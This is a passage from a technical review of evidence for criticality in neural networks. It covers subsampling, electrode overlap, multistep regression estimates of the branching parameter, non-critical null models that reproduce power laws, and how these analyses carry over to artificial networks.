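The arrangement of the recorded sites also affects the measured distribution of avalanche sizes. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg, 2022) compares random sampling with window sampling, which records every unit in one small area. Random sampling of a sandpile roughly preserves the shape of the size distribution. Window sampling changes its slope and adds peaks at the number of recorded units and at multiples of it, because sandpile avalanches are compact and one that enters a small window usually fills it. Electrode arrays are closer to windows than to random samples, but most of the theory assumes random sampling.

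### Scaling up from a subsample

Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, worked out what random sampling does to avalanche sizes. They assume that the experimenter sees each event with probability p, independently of the others, and that one avalanche in the full network counts as one avalanche in the sample, even if none of its events are visible. The observed distribution is then

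P_sub(s) = Σ_k P(k) · C(k, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(k−s)

where k is the true size and C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s events out of k.

Under this formula an exponential distribution stays exponential, with a different decay rate. A power law does not stay a power law. It bends at small sizes and approaches the original slope only at large ones, where an avalanche of size s shows up with about p·s events. This gives the scaling rule

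P(s) ≈ p · P_sub(p·s)

When only 1% of events are recorded (p = 0.01), avalanches with 10 visible events correspond to true avalanches of about 1,000 events. The factor p appears because roughly a hundred different true sizes around 1,000 are all seen as size 10.

An experimenter can discard neurons from a recording to get avalanche distributions for smaller and smaller sampled fractions p. If the full network has power-law avalanches, the rule places all these distributions on one curve, except for the bend at small sizes. In a subcritical network the curves separate, because an exponential tail scales differently. Suppose the frequency of avalanches falls with size s as e^(−0.01s). For a 10% sample, the rule predicts a decay rate of 0.1, and the exact value is 0.096. For a 1% sample, it predicts 1.0, and the exact value is 0.70.

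Levina and Priesemann applied the test to cultures of about 50,000 rat neurons, recorded with 59 electrodes as the cultures aged. The curves collapsed only in the more mature cultures. There, the observed power law covered three orders of magnitude, and by the scaling rule it would cover six in the full network.

That extrapolation needs some caution. The rule holds as long as the exponential decay rate is small compared with p, so a collapse shows that any cutoff lies well above 1/p events, or about 1,000 in these cultures. A slightly subcritical network could have a cutoff that large. The derivation also uses only the size distribution, so a noncritical process with power-law avalanches would also produce a collapse.

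The test also depends on the bin width. Levina and Priesemann sampled 128 of the 16,384 units in a critical branching model. With bins one step wide, avalanches broke apart and the curves did not collapse. With bins of 32 steps or more, the distribution no longer changed with bin width and the curves collapsed. Such a stable range exists only if the pauses between avalanches are much longer than the avalanches. The mature cultures met this condition, since their distributions hardly changed between bins of 0.25 and 8 milliseconds. Spike recordings from living animals generally don't meet it, so the rule can't simply be applied to them.

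### Electrodes that overlap

Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann (2019), in *A unified picture of neuronal avalanches*, simulated 160,000 neurons on a flat sheet, each connected to about 1,000 nearby others. They set m to 0, 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999 per 2-millisecond step and adjusted the outside input so that neurons fired about once per second in every case. At m = 0 the neurons fired independently. The network's memory time was 19 milliseconds at m = 0.9 and about 1.6 seconds at m = 0.999.

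Neto and colleagues recorded each network in two ways with an array of 64 virtual electrodes. For spikes, each electrode registered only the nearest neuron. For the simulated field potential, each electrode added up the spikes of all neurons, weighted by one over each neuron's distance from the electrode, and a peak counted as an event if it exceeded three standard deviations. They used the same avalanche analysis for both types of recording.

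With electrodes 0.4 mm apart and 8-millisecond bins, the spike recordings distinguished all four networks, and only the one with m = 0.999 produced a power law. In the field potentials, the networks with m = 0.9, 0.98 and 0.999 looked practically the same, all with a power law with exponent 1.5, and only the network of independent neurons looked different.

The overlap explains much of this. One spike raises the signal at several electrodes, so neighbouring signals are correlated even when the neurons fire independently. Moving the electrodes closer together strengthens the correlation and makes avalanches larger. With 4-millisecond bins, Neto and colleagues found the following:

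| Distance between electrodes | Shape of the size distribution | Apparent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | peak near 64, the number of electrodes | supercritical |
| 0.25 mm | power law up to 64 | critical |
| 0.5 mm | drops well before 64 | subcritical |

Electrode spacing affected these results more than m did. Wider bins could also make up for greater spacing, since electrodes 0.4 mm apart gave a critical-looking result with 8-millisecond bins.

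Neto and colleagues also estimated the branching parameter in the traditional way, from the ratio of events in successive bins. The estimate was 1 for the same combinations of spacing and bin width that gave a clean power law. This weakens an argument for the 2003 result, which is that an exponent of 1.5 and a branching parameter near 1 appeared at the same bin width. In this model, both values can appear together even when the true branching parameter m is 0.9.

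That does not mean the 2003 cultures were subcritical. The distances in the simulation depend on an assumed gap of 0.05 mm between neurons, so they don't translate directly to living tissue. Spike recordings from other cultures, which avoid the overlap, also show power laws. It is also uncertain how far a field potential spreads. In 2009, Priesemann and colleagues argued that nearby sources dominate when electrodes are 0.5 to 1 mm apart, because the signal falls at least with the square of the distance. Neto and colleagues also tried a square law, and their results stayed qualitatively the same.

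Coarse-sampling can also hide signs of criticality. Avalanches in the simulated field potentials reached only about 64 events, one per electrode. If mean size grows as the square of duration, durations can reach only about 8 time bins, which is too few for a reliable fit. In the nearly critical network, three estimates of γ from the field potentials were 0.74, 1.62 and 1.74, while the estimates from spikes agreed with one another. A mismatch between exponents measured from field potentials may therefore come from the electrode array.

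### Estimating m when most neurons are missing

In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, Wilting and Priesemann use multistep regression, a method based on how quickly the correlation between present and future activity decays, rather than on avalanches.

Let A_t be the number of active neurons at step t. Since a fraction m^k of any excess activity remains after k steps, the covariance between A_t and A_(t+k) is m^k·Var(A). Dividing by the variance gives m^k, which is the slope of a regression of later activity on earlier activity. The conventional estimate of m is this slope at a lag of one step.

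Now suppose the experimenter sees each event with probability p. The observed count a_t equals p·A_t on average, plus random sampling noise. The noise at one step is independent of the noise at any other, so it does not contribute to the covariance between steps, which becomes p²·m^k·Var(A). But the noise does increase the variance of the observed counts. The slope at lag k is therefore

r_k = b · m^k, where b = p² · Var(A) / Var(a)

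Whenever sampling adds noise, the factor b is below 1, so the one-step estimate, b·m, is too low. A longer recording does not correct this bias. However, b is the same at every lag, so each slope is still m times the one before. Multistep regression measures the slopes at many lags and fits b and m together, so the experimenter does not need to know how many neurons are missing.

In a process with m = 0.98, suppose each active neuron activates a Poisson-distributed number of others, and the input is Poisson-distributed with a mean of 2 per step. The mean activity is 2/(1 − 0.98) = 100. At each step, a fraction m² of the previous variance carries over, the 100 active neurons add 98, and the input adds 2. The variance therefore settles at 100/(1 − 0.98²), or about 2,525.

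If the experimenter sees 1% of events, the mean count is 1. Real fluctuations contribute 0.01² × 2,525 ≈ 0.25 to the variance of the count, and sampling noise contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99, so b = 0.25/1.24 ≈ 0.20.

| Lag k | Slope with every event visible | Slope with 1% visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.074 |

The one-step estimate is 0.20, which would mean that the network's activity decays in less than one step. The ratio of the second slope to the first is 0.195/0.199 = 0.98, the correct value. In practice two lags are not enough, because in a recording of 10,000 steps chance shifts each slope by around 0.01, more than the 0.004 difference between them. Fitting many lags makes the decay much easier to measure.

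In a simulated network of 10,000 neurons with m = 0.99, the one-step estimate was 0.37 from 100 neurons and 0.02 from a single neuron. Multistep regression returned the correct value from both samples, using recordings of up to ten million steps. Wilting and Priesemann also tested it on measles in Germany, where doctors report nearly every case. The two methods agreed on the full data, but when the researchers randomly discarded cases, the one-step estimate fell and the multistep estimate stayed the same.

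### The "slightly subcritical" cortex

Wilting and Priesemann then applied the method to spikes from the hippocampus of rats, the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. With 4-millisecond bins, m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.984. This range corresponds to memory times of about 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds. For the cat's 50 neurons, the one-step estimate was only 0.27, which could easily be misread as a sign of nearly independent firing.

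An earlier study, *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state*, came to a similar conclusion by comparing avalanches in animals with avalanches in models. Subsampling a critical model made its avalanche size distribution change with bin width, as in the animals, but only until the bins were wide enough to bridge the gaps left by unseen neurons. In the animals, the distribution kept changing from 0.5 to 128 milliseconds, so subsampling could not fully explain the effect. The models matched the recordings only with stronger outside input and an m slightly below 1. The study suggests that being slightly subcritical gives the brain a safety margin against the runaway activity associated with epilepsy.

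Together with the simulations by Neto and colleagues, this could explain why field potentials and spikes give different results. A cortex at m = 0.98 would produce power laws in field potentials, where the electrodes' signals overlap, but not in spikes. Dehghani and colleagues' recordings fit this pattern. Bellay and colleagues' results are harder to explain, because they found power-law spike avalanches in awake rats. They recorded 25 to 35 neurons, about 10% of those in their field of view, and saw no power law under anaesthesia. Since the sampling was the same in both states, they concluded that it was not a major factor. This is good evidence that the two states differ, but weaker evidence that the awake exponent is right, because the recorded neurons are a much smaller share of the surrounding cortex than of the field of view.

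The estimates also don't rule out quasi-criticality. Wilting and Priesemann acknowledge that constant input, or a neuron's refractory period after each spike, may limit how close m can get to 1. If so, a median of 0.984 might be as close to critical as a driven network can get.

### What the estimator assumes

A researcher can get a memory time directly from a decay in correlation, but needs several further assumptions to interpret that time as a property of the connections between neurons.

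The first assumption is that the process is stationary, meaning that its mean and its response to input stay the same. If the input rises steadily during a recording, or jumps between two levels, the counts are correlated over long lags and the estimate of m is too high. Wilting and Priesemann therefore excluded recordings in which a straight line, or an exponential with a constant added, fitted the slopes much better than a plain exponential. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* extends the method to changing input, and Levina and colleagues describe this extension as suited to experiments that repeat the same input in every trial.

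The method also assumes a single timescale. If half the neurons belong to a circuit with a memory of 20 steps and half to one with a memory of 500, the slopes follow a sum of two exponentials, so a single fitted m describes neither circuit. Levina and colleagues point to a newer Bayesian method that can compare models with several timescales and oscillations.

Input must also be uncorrelated from one step to the next, and violations are hard to detect. Suppose the neurons don't affect each other, so m is 0, but they share an input whose strength has a memory of 50 steps. The correlation between counts k steps apart then decays as 0.98^k, and multistep regression estimates m as 0.98. The checks for stationarity would not catch this, because the decay is exactly exponential.

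Pausch (2021), in *From Neuronal Spikes to Avalanches*, raises another objection, that real neurons don't fire in fixed time steps. In a continuous-time branching process, correlations decay at the rate s·(1 − m), where s is the rate at which individual signals branch or die out, so measuring the decay gives only the product of s and 1 − m. A memory time of 200 milliseconds is consistent with m = 0.98 if each signal lasts 4 milliseconds on average, and with m = 0.9 if it lasts 20. Wilting and Priesemann chose 4 milliseconds to reflect the time a spike takes to travel from one neuron to the next. That choice is reasonable, but their estimate of the distance from the critical point depends on it.

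### Critical models that reproduce the measured exponents

In their 2019 experiment on anaesthetised rats, Fontenele and colleagues found exponents that satisfied the exponent relation but did not match a branching process, with γ about 1.3 instead of 2. They took this as evidence for a different kind of critical point. *Subsampled directed-percolation models explain scaling relations experimentally observed in the brain* (Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues, 2020) showed that an ordinary critical point, that of directed percolation, could produce the same exponents when the model was subsampled. Directed percolation is the broad class of spreading models that includes the branching process.

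Their main model had 100,000 neurons, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. They recorded 100 of the neurons and analysed the spikes exactly as they analysed new recordings from five rats.

| | τ_s | τ_d | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all neurons | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Model, 100 neurons | 1.65 | 1.87 | 1.34 |
| Rats | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

A second model, with random connections, gave similar results. In the main model, with 1-millisecond bins, the exponent relation held when Carvalho and colleagues sampled around 1% of the neurons, failed at around 10%, and held again when they sampled all of them. The exponents were correct only with full sampling, so agreement with the relation does not show that the exponents are right.

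Carvalho and colleagues note that their models are sufficient but not necessary to explain the data. Field potentials from turtle cortex follow the same relation between exponents, although missing neurons should affect these recordings less.

The models matched the rats only at or slightly above the critical point. That range is numerically close to the subcritical estimate, although the two seem to contradict each other. In the main model, the strength of inhibition, g, sets the network's state. Excitation and inhibition cancel on average at g = 4, and the critical point is at g = 1.5, so m is (4 − g)/2.5. The matching range of g, about 1.47 to 1.50, gives an m between 1.00 and 1.01 per millisecond. Wilting and Priesemann's median of 0.984 per 4 milliseconds is 0.996 per millisecond. The two studies also treat input differently. Carvalho and colleagues start a new avalanche only when the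 network is silent, whereas Wilting and Priesemann assume constant input. Choosing between the two readings would require fitting a constantly driven version of the model to the rat data.

### Recovering γ with wider bins

*The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality* reports γ = 2 for mouse recordings analyzed with wide bins and a threshold on the total number of spikes. It also tests this method on a simulation of one million neurons, in which outside input made about 20 neurons fire at every step.

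Raising this threshold lowered γ from 2 towards 1.3, even with every neuron recorded. When activity dips below the threshold, the avalanche appears to end although it is still spreading. The same happens when it passes through unrecorded neurons. The two effects were interchangeable in this model. A threshold of 3,000 spikes in the full network had the same effect on γ as a threshold of 3 spikes in a 0.1% sample.

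With all neurons visible and a threshold of 1,000 spikes, widening the bins beyond eight steps brought γ back to 2. This also worked with 1,000 of the million neurons, but not with 100. The exponent relation, γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1), still failed. As the bins widened, τ_s fell and eventually passed through 1, where the denominator is zero. In the mouse recordings, the difference between γ and the value from this formula was also erratic.

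The correction failed when the model was not close to critical, so the study treats a recovered value of 2 as a sensitive sign of criticality. It estimates that recovery puts the inhibition strength, g, within about 0.05, or 1.4%, of its critical value of 3.5. But excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in this model, so small changes in inhibition have large effects. For large bursts, m is roughly (4 − g)/0.5, so a change of 0.05 in g moves m by 0.1 from its critical value of 1. An m of 0.98 is well within that range, so the mouse result may be compatible with a slightly subcritical cortex.

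### What carries over to artificial networks

A researcher can read every unit of an artificial network at every step, but several common choices can still have the same effect as subsampling. For example, recording one layer of a larger network is a form of window sampling. If the network is recurrent, an avalanche can leave the recorded layer, continue elsewhere and return, and the analysis will count it as two.

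Thresholds can also split avalanches. A unit at 1.9 standard deviations from its mean counts as silent under a threshold of 2, but it still passes its activation on. A signal can therefore spread below the threshold for several steps and then reappear. This problem is smaller with spikes, because a neuron that does not spike usually has much less effect on its targets.

Averaging units into channels before looking for events recreates the problem of overlapping electrodes, especially if the same unit contributes to several channels. Even single units overlap to some extent. In a fully connected layer, two units with similar weights tend to cross the threshold together even though neither affects the other.

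Any result also depends on which inputs the researcher samples, and how many. The correlations in text violate an assumption of multistep regression. Feeding a recurrent network the same tokens in random order would remove most of these correlations, but it may also put the network into a state it never enters when processing ordinary text.

These errors are much easier to find in an artificial network than in a brain because researchers have full access to the network. If a branching process describes the network and every event is visible, b equals 1, so the one-step and multistep estimates should agree. A one-step estimate of 0.6 alongside a multistep estimate of 0.98 would mean that the counts miss part of the activity or that the process is not a simple branching process. Researchers can also discard random units or change the threshold, and check whether the estimate changes. They can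 also measure branching more directly, which is rarely possible in an animal, by running the network twice on the same input, switching on one extra unit in the second run, and counting how many additional units become active at the next step.

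## Null models: non-critical systems that pass the tests

Unlike sampling studies, which start from networks that can be critical, null-model studies start from systems with no critical point, or at least none that arises from neurons affecting each other. They apply the same tests to these systems as to brain recordings. If one of these systems passes a test, a brain recording that passes it is poor evidence of criticality.

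### Random walks

Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, analysed negative LFP peaks and found event sizes close to a power law. Surrogate signals gave similar results, so they suggested that any thresholded random signal may look like a power law on log-log axes. The brain data and the random processes both failed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, while a simulated self-organised critical network passed. The test is a less reliable sign of criticality than this contrast suggests, because the critical model of Priesemann and colleagues later failed a similar test.

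In *Being critical of criticality in the brain*, Beggs and Timme (2012) replied that some of the critics' recordings had only about eight electrodes. They also rejected an argument based on positive LFP peaks, which have little to do with spikes but gave power laws too. They said the positive and negative peaks could have different causes, which is true but shows only that criticality remains possible. Beggs and Timme agreed that a power law alone proves little, and they relied on three further tests. The power law should disappear when an experimenter tunes the network away from the critical point, the exponents should satisfy the exponent relation, and the data should collapse onto a single curve.

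A random walk can pass all three tests. In this model, the number of active neurons rises by one when a fair coin lands heads and falls by one when it lands tails. An avalanche starts when the number rises above zero and ends when it returns to zero, and its size is the sum of the numbers along the way. For example, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0 active neurons, so the avalanche has size 7.

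The duration exponent, τ_d = 3/2, follows from the walk's expected height. Because the coin is fair, a walk that starts at height 1 still has an expected height of 1 after t steps, if walks that have ended count as zero. Walks that are still going have typically reached a height of about √t, so the probability that a walk is still going must be about 1/√t. The distribution of durations is the rate at which this probability falls, which is proportional to d^(−3/2) at duration d.

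An avalanche of duration d reaches a height of about √d, so its size is about d·√d and γ = 3/2. To be larger than s, it has to last longer than about s^(2/3), which has probability (s^(2/3))^(−1/2) = s^(−1/3). The distribution of sizes therefore falls as s^(−4/3), and τ_s = 4/3. The exponent relation holds exactly:

(3/2 − 1)/(4/3 − 1) = 3/2

The same argument gives the exponents of the critical branching process. The random change per step in that process grows roughly as √A, where A is the number of active units, so surviving avalanches reach an activity of about t instead of √t. The survival probability then falls as 1/t, and the exponents are τ_d = 2, γ = 2 and τ_s = 3/2. Both processes satisfy the relation, although their exponents differ.

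Beggs simulated two billion coin tosses, turning negative excursions into positive ones, and measured τ_s = 1.32, τ_d = 1.49 and γ = 1.50. Truncated power laws fitted the sizes and durations better than the alternatives, the exponent relation held to within 3%, and the avalanche shapes collapsed. The process also passes the tuning test, because the power laws disappear if the coin is biased. Beggs accepts that it might count as critical in some sense, since a fair coin is a special value in the same way as m = 1. But any such criticality would be a property of the coin, because the neurons in this model do not affect each other.

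### Mixtures of exponentials

A random walk needs a fair coin to produce a power law, but other mechanisms produce one without such fine-tuning. Beggs and Timme mention a process that grows exponentially and stops at a random time. If it grows as e^(gt) and has a constant chance ν of stopping per unit of time, it exceeds size s only if it lasts longer than ln(s)/g. This happens with probability e^(−ν·ln(s)/g) = s^(−ν/g), so the distribution of sizes has exponent 1 + ν/g. The exponent takes the well-known value of 3/2 when the stopping rate is half the growth rate.

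Pooling different exponential distributions has a similar effect. Suppose that avalanche sizes at any one moment are exponential, with density r·e^(−rs), but that the rate r varies during the recording. Let r follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape k and density b^k·r^(k−1)·e^(−br)/Γ(k). The pooled density is then

P(s) = ∫ r·e^(−rs) · b^k·r^(k−1)·e^(−br)/Γ(k) dr = k·b^k/(s + b)^(k+1)

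For sizes well above b, this is a power law with exponent k + 1, so k = 1/2 gives 3/2. A gamma distribution with k = 1/2 is common, since the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero follows one. With k = 1/2 and b = 1, half of all avalanches are larger than 3, 10% are larger than 99, and 1% are larger than 9,999. If sizes followed a single exponential with the same median, only about one avalanche in nine billion would be larger than 99.

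The tail depends only on how common very small decay rates are, since these produce the largest avalanches. A recording that combines quiet and active periods could therefore contain a power law that is absent from each period on its own. Dehghani and colleagues fitted their spike data with a sum of two exponentials, which is a mixture with only two rates. A researcher can check for this effect by dividing a recording by brain state and fitting each part separately, provided the rate does not also vary within each state.

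### Independent neurons with a shared rate

Touboul and Destexhe (2017), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, extended the argument to simulated neurons using the Brunel network, a standard model of sparsely connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons. At some settings, the neurons fire steadily and out of step, so there are no silent periods and no avalanches. At others, they fire in irregular bursts separated by silence. In this bursting regime, Touboul and Destexhe found power laws for avalanche sizes and durations, with p-values of at least 0.99 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and the avalanche shapes collapsed onto a single curve when rescaled.

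Touboul and Destexhe argue that the Brunel network was not critical, because the power laws appeared throughout the bursting regime, away from any transition, and because activity recovered from a disturbance within milliseconds. Beggs later showed that the network has what looks like a critical point. He switched off the outside input, stimulated a fifth of 8,000 neurons once, and found that activity decayed most slowly when inhibition was 2.99 times as strong as excitation. Touboul and Destexhe had measured their avalanches at a ratio of 5, with strong outside input, so his result does not explain their power laws.

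They then removed the connections altogether, and the exponents hardly changed. In this version, 2,000 neurons fired independently, but all at the same fluctuating rate. The rate followed an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards its mean, and the neurons were silent whenever the process went below zero.

| System | τ_s | τ_d | γ measured | γ from the exponent relation |
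|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Coin tosses (Beggs) | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Bursting Brunel network (Touboul and Destexhe) | 1.42 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 2.64 |
| Independent neurons, shared rate (Touboul and Destexhe) | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| Rats (Carvalho and colleagues) | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.35 |

Independent neurons can have an avalanche duration exponent of 2 because their durations follow a mixture of exponential distributions. Suppose each of n neurons is silent in a given time bin with probability q, so all are silent with probability x = q^n. If q hardly changes during an avalanche, the probability of a silent bin followed by d active bins and another silent bin is x²·(1 − x)^d. For a fixed x, this probability falls exponentially with d.

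Now let q vary slowly over the recording. When n is large, the whole population falls silent only if q is very close to 1. As long as such values occur with some ordinary frequency, the density of x there is proportional to 1/x, whatever the rest of the distribution of q looks like. Averaging over x gives

P(d) ∝ ∫ x·(1 − x)^d dx = 1/((d + 1)(d + 2))

which approaches d^(−2). A third of avalanches last one bin, and an avalanche of 100 bins is 78 times rarer than one of 10 bins.

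Touboul and Destexhe also derive γ = 3/2 in this limit, which seems too high. Calculated directly, the mean size grows roughly as d·ln d, which resembles a power law with an exponent of about 1.25 between 10 and 100 bins. Their simulations probably give higher values because the shared rate rises and falls within each avalanche, as in the random walk.

Neither of their two systems satisfied the exponent relation. The relation follows from two power laws and a tight link between size and duration, so at least one of those conditions must have failed over the range they fitted. In 2017, the relation still appeared to distinguish these null models from critical systems.

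A hidden shared variable can also produce Zipf's law, which some physicists have read as a sign of a critical point. To test for the law, researchers treat each pattern of active and silent neurons as a word and rank the words by frequency. The law holds if the frequency of the word of rank R is proportional to 1/R. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta showed in 2014 that this happens in large populations whenever a fluctuating, unobserved variable affects all the neurons.

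A group of 100 independent neurons, each active 2% of the time, has about 18,000 typical patterns, each with a probability of around 1 in 18,000. At 5% activity, it has about 420 million, each with a probability of around 1 in 420 million. If the shared rate drifts between these levels, a pattern's rank is always roughly one over its probability, which is Zipf's law.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham extended this explanation in 2016 to word frequencies in text and to recordings of many neurons. Recordings from mouse hippocampus had also shown power-law scaling when researchers merged neurons into larger and larger groups. In 2021, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman reproduced that scaling with simulated neurons that had no connections and only responded to a few slowly changing signals. In a language model, the text acts as such a signal because it drives every unit at once.

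### The exponent relation without controls

*Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (Destexhe and Touboul, 2021) describes the test that Fontenele and colleagues used in 2019. They fitted power laws to avalanche sizes and durations up to a cutoff, compared each fit with a log-normal using a score that penalises extra parameters, and classified a system as critical if its exponents satisfied the exponent relation. Freely moving and anaesthetised mammals, reptile nervous tissue and slice cultures all passed in a certain regime of activity.

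Destexhe and Touboul were surprised by so much agreement, since it is hard to see why a deeply anaesthetised brain or a culture in a dish would be in an optimal state for processing information. Their main objection was that the study had no non-critical controls, so nobody had checked whether a non-critical system would fail the test.

They used the bursting Brunel network and the independent neurons with a shared rate as controls. All 32,000 fitted distributions passed the comparison with the log-normal. Over a range of cutoffs, the exponents were also statistically consistent with the relation. The same two systems had violated it in 2017, and the cutoffs account for the difference. Fontenele and colleagues had set some of their cutoffs at only 15 to 25 time bins, so their fits mainly describe short avalanches and provide little information about the tail, where a critical system should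 differ most from a non-critical one.

Both studies share a weakness, which is that they count the lack of a significant difference between the measured and predicted γ as agreement, and small samples make that result more likely. Destexhe and Touboul compared only 14 simulations at a time, to match the original sample. Choosing the cutoffs in advance would make the test stricter, and so would requiring the two values to agree within a stated margin.

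A non-critical network can pass the test in one state and fail it in another. The Brunel network, for example, has avalanches when it bursts and none when it fires steadily. Fontenele and colleagues found signs of criticality in their rats only at moderate synchrony, so not every recording passed, but this selectivity doesn't rule out a non-critical explanation.

Destexhe and Touboul conclude that the simplest explanation of the data does not require criticality. The simulations don't fully support that conclusion, because the subsampled critical models of Carvalho and colleagues also reproduce the rat exponents. The simulations show that the exponent relation can't distinguish a critical explanation from a non-critical one when the cutoffs are adjustable.

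### Drugs, shuffling and long memory

Beggs concedes that random walks produce many of the signatures, but he argues that experiments can distinguish living networks from them. If neurons only followed an outside signal, weakening the connections between them should not affect the power laws, but it does. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition, disrupted the power law in fresh slices, and washing the drug out moved the activity back towards one. Blocking excitation disrupted power laws in slice cultures. In zebrafish larvae, heptanol, which blocks direct electrical junctions between cells, worsened the shape collapse.

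This reply works against the models with no connections. It doesn't rule out shared input altogether, because the drugs also change how strongly neurons respond to that input and how often they fire. It also doesn't work against the Brunel network, whose bursts depend on its connections even though it is not at a critical point. The drug experiments are evidence that interactions between neurons matter, which is a weaker claim than criticality.

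Beggs and Timme describe small avalanches under drugs that block excitation, an excess of very large ones under drugs that block inhibition, and a power law in between. Three conditions are too few to show whether the power law holds at a single balance of excitation and inhibition or across a broad range. Telling these apart would require measuring avalanches at many closely spaced doses.

Another common control is shuffling, which moves each neuron's spikes to random times. This keeps the neuron's firing rate but destroys its coordination with other neurons. The power law usually disappears, which rules out independent neurons firing at constant rates as the explanation. However, shuffling also destroys any shared fluctuation in rate, so it can't distinguish shared input from interactions. A better control is to estimate the population's rate over time and generate independent spikes from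 it. When Touboul and Destexhe did this with the rate from the bursting Brunel network, the power laws remained.

Beggs also argues that the random walk lacks the long-range temporal correlations of a brain. The spread of a signal's running total grows as L^H, where L is the length of the time window and H is the Hurst exponent. The coin tosses have an H of about 0.5, the value for independent steps, while human electroencephalography gives values between 0.55 and 0.85.

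The comparison is not quite fair, because the neurons in that model follow the height of the walk, not the individual tosses. The height changes slowly, and its running total spreads as L^1.5. The argument works better against the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck version, where the rate's correlation with its past fades after a while, but a slower shared signal would have a longer memory. Beggs notes that a critical branching process on its own has correlations only as long as its longest avalanche. Models reach an H of up to 1 when they include slow homeostatic adjustment. Long memory is a poor way to separate critical networks from non-critical ones, because the standard critical model lacks it too.

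### Slow resources

Sipling and colleagues offer a non-critical explanation that does depend on interactions between neurons. Their model has a fast variable ρ for electrical activity and a slow variable R for the resources that activity uses up:

dρ/dt = F(ρ, R)

dR/dt = G(ρ, R)/τ_D

F and G describe how each variable responds to both, and τ_D is the ratio of the slow timescale to the fast one. R carries the memory of past activity. Resources in the brain recover on many timescales. Packets of neurotransmitter at a synapse take seconds to refill, and stores of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, take seconds to minutes.

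Sun and colleagues simulated such a model on a square lattice and found power laws for values of τ_D from about 25 to 82. Below that range there was very little activity, and above it the activity never stopped. Sipling and colleagues argue from these results that such a wide range is more naturally a phase with long-range correlations than a critical point. But a critical point also looks broad in a small system, so their argument needs evidence that the range stays as wide on ever larger lattices.

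The proposed experiment would measure the width of this range in living tissue. It uses neurons cultured on an electrode array, with optical sensors that show how quickly synapses recycle their packets of neurotransmitter. Gradually increasing doses of 2-deoxyglucose, which slows ATP production, should lengthen τ_D. If the culture sits at a critical point, its avalanche distributions should soon become exponential. If it is in a broad phase of long-range order, the power laws should persist over many doses.

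This is a better test than measuring another set of exponents, because the two theories predict different outcomes. The main difficulty is that neurons short of energy may also fire less, so the drug could change excitability along with the timescale. The experimenter would need to measure both and compensate for any change in excitability.

Recovery after a disturbance does not distinguish between the theories. Ma and colleagues found that closing one of an animal's eyes disrupted the power laws in its visual cortex, and that the power laws returned over about a day. Supporters of criticality read this as the brain regulating itself back to a critical point. Sipling and colleagues reply that slow resources would also need time to rebuild the correlations. They add that their mechanism meets Beggs's requirements for collective behaviour and long temporal correlations. His replies to random-walk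 models therefore do not rule out this explanation.

### Critical models fitted to data

Some evidence for criticality comes from statistical models rather than avalanches. Researchers fit a model to the patterns of active and silent neurons and ask whether it is near a critical point. They usually use a maximum-entropy model, which reproduces chosen averages, such as firing rates and pairwise correlations, and assumes as little else as possible. Because this model has the same form as the model of spins in iron, researchers can give it a temperature T by dividing all its fitted parameters by T, so T = 1 gives the model fitted to the data. They look for a peak in the specific heat, which measures fluctuations in the model's energy, and take a peak near T = 1 that grows with the number of neurons as a sign of criticality.

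Nonnenmacher and colleagues showed in 2017 that random subsampling can cause this growth. The reason is easiest to see for the susceptibility, which is the variance of total activity divided by the number of neurons and should also peak at a critical point. The susceptibility is v·(1 + (n − 1)·c) for n neurons with individual variance v and average correlation c. Picking neurons at random from a recording leaves c unchanged on average. With c = 0.01, the susceptibility is 1.09v for 10 neurons, 1.99v for 100 and about 11v for 1,000. It keeps growing whatever causes the correlations, even a stimulus that all the neurons share.

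*Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (Simões, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 15 recordings of rat slice cultures, made with 60 electrodes. An earlier study had used the cultures' avalanches to classify five as critical, five with reduced excitation as subcritical and five with reduced inhibition as supercritical. Models of the critical cultures showed the expected peaks, but models of the supercritical cultures showed equally strong ones. Only the subcritical cultures looked different, and even among these, a culture treated with just one of the two drugs looked critical.

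The fitted models' failure to tell critical from supercritical cultures could mean that the cultures were misclassified, since their classification depends on avalanche statistics. Simões and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a simulated network whose state they set themselves, and the fitted models again failed to tell the two states apart. In the cultures, the peak susceptibility grew with the number of electrodes n as n^0.91 in the critical group and n^1.08 in the supercritical group. Both exponents are close to 1, the value random subsampling produces once n·c is large. Simões and colleagues warn against reading these exponents as a proper test of scaling with system size.

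Fitting can also favour critical models for a more general reason, which Mastromatteo and Marsili described in 2011. Near a critical point, a small change in a model's parameters greatly changes the data it generates. Many different datasets therefore correspond to nearly the same parameters, so fitted models cluster near the critical point.

In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) fitted a model to each of 146 mouse recordings, most of 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. The model counts an active neuron as +1 and a silent one as −1, and has two parameters, a bias h towards activity or silence and a coupling J between all pairs of neurons. They fitted h and J to only two numbers per recording, the mean activity M and the strength of correlations χ. The recordings differed nearly a hundredfold in χ, yet all the fitted models lay close to the critical line, where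 h = 0 and J is above 1.

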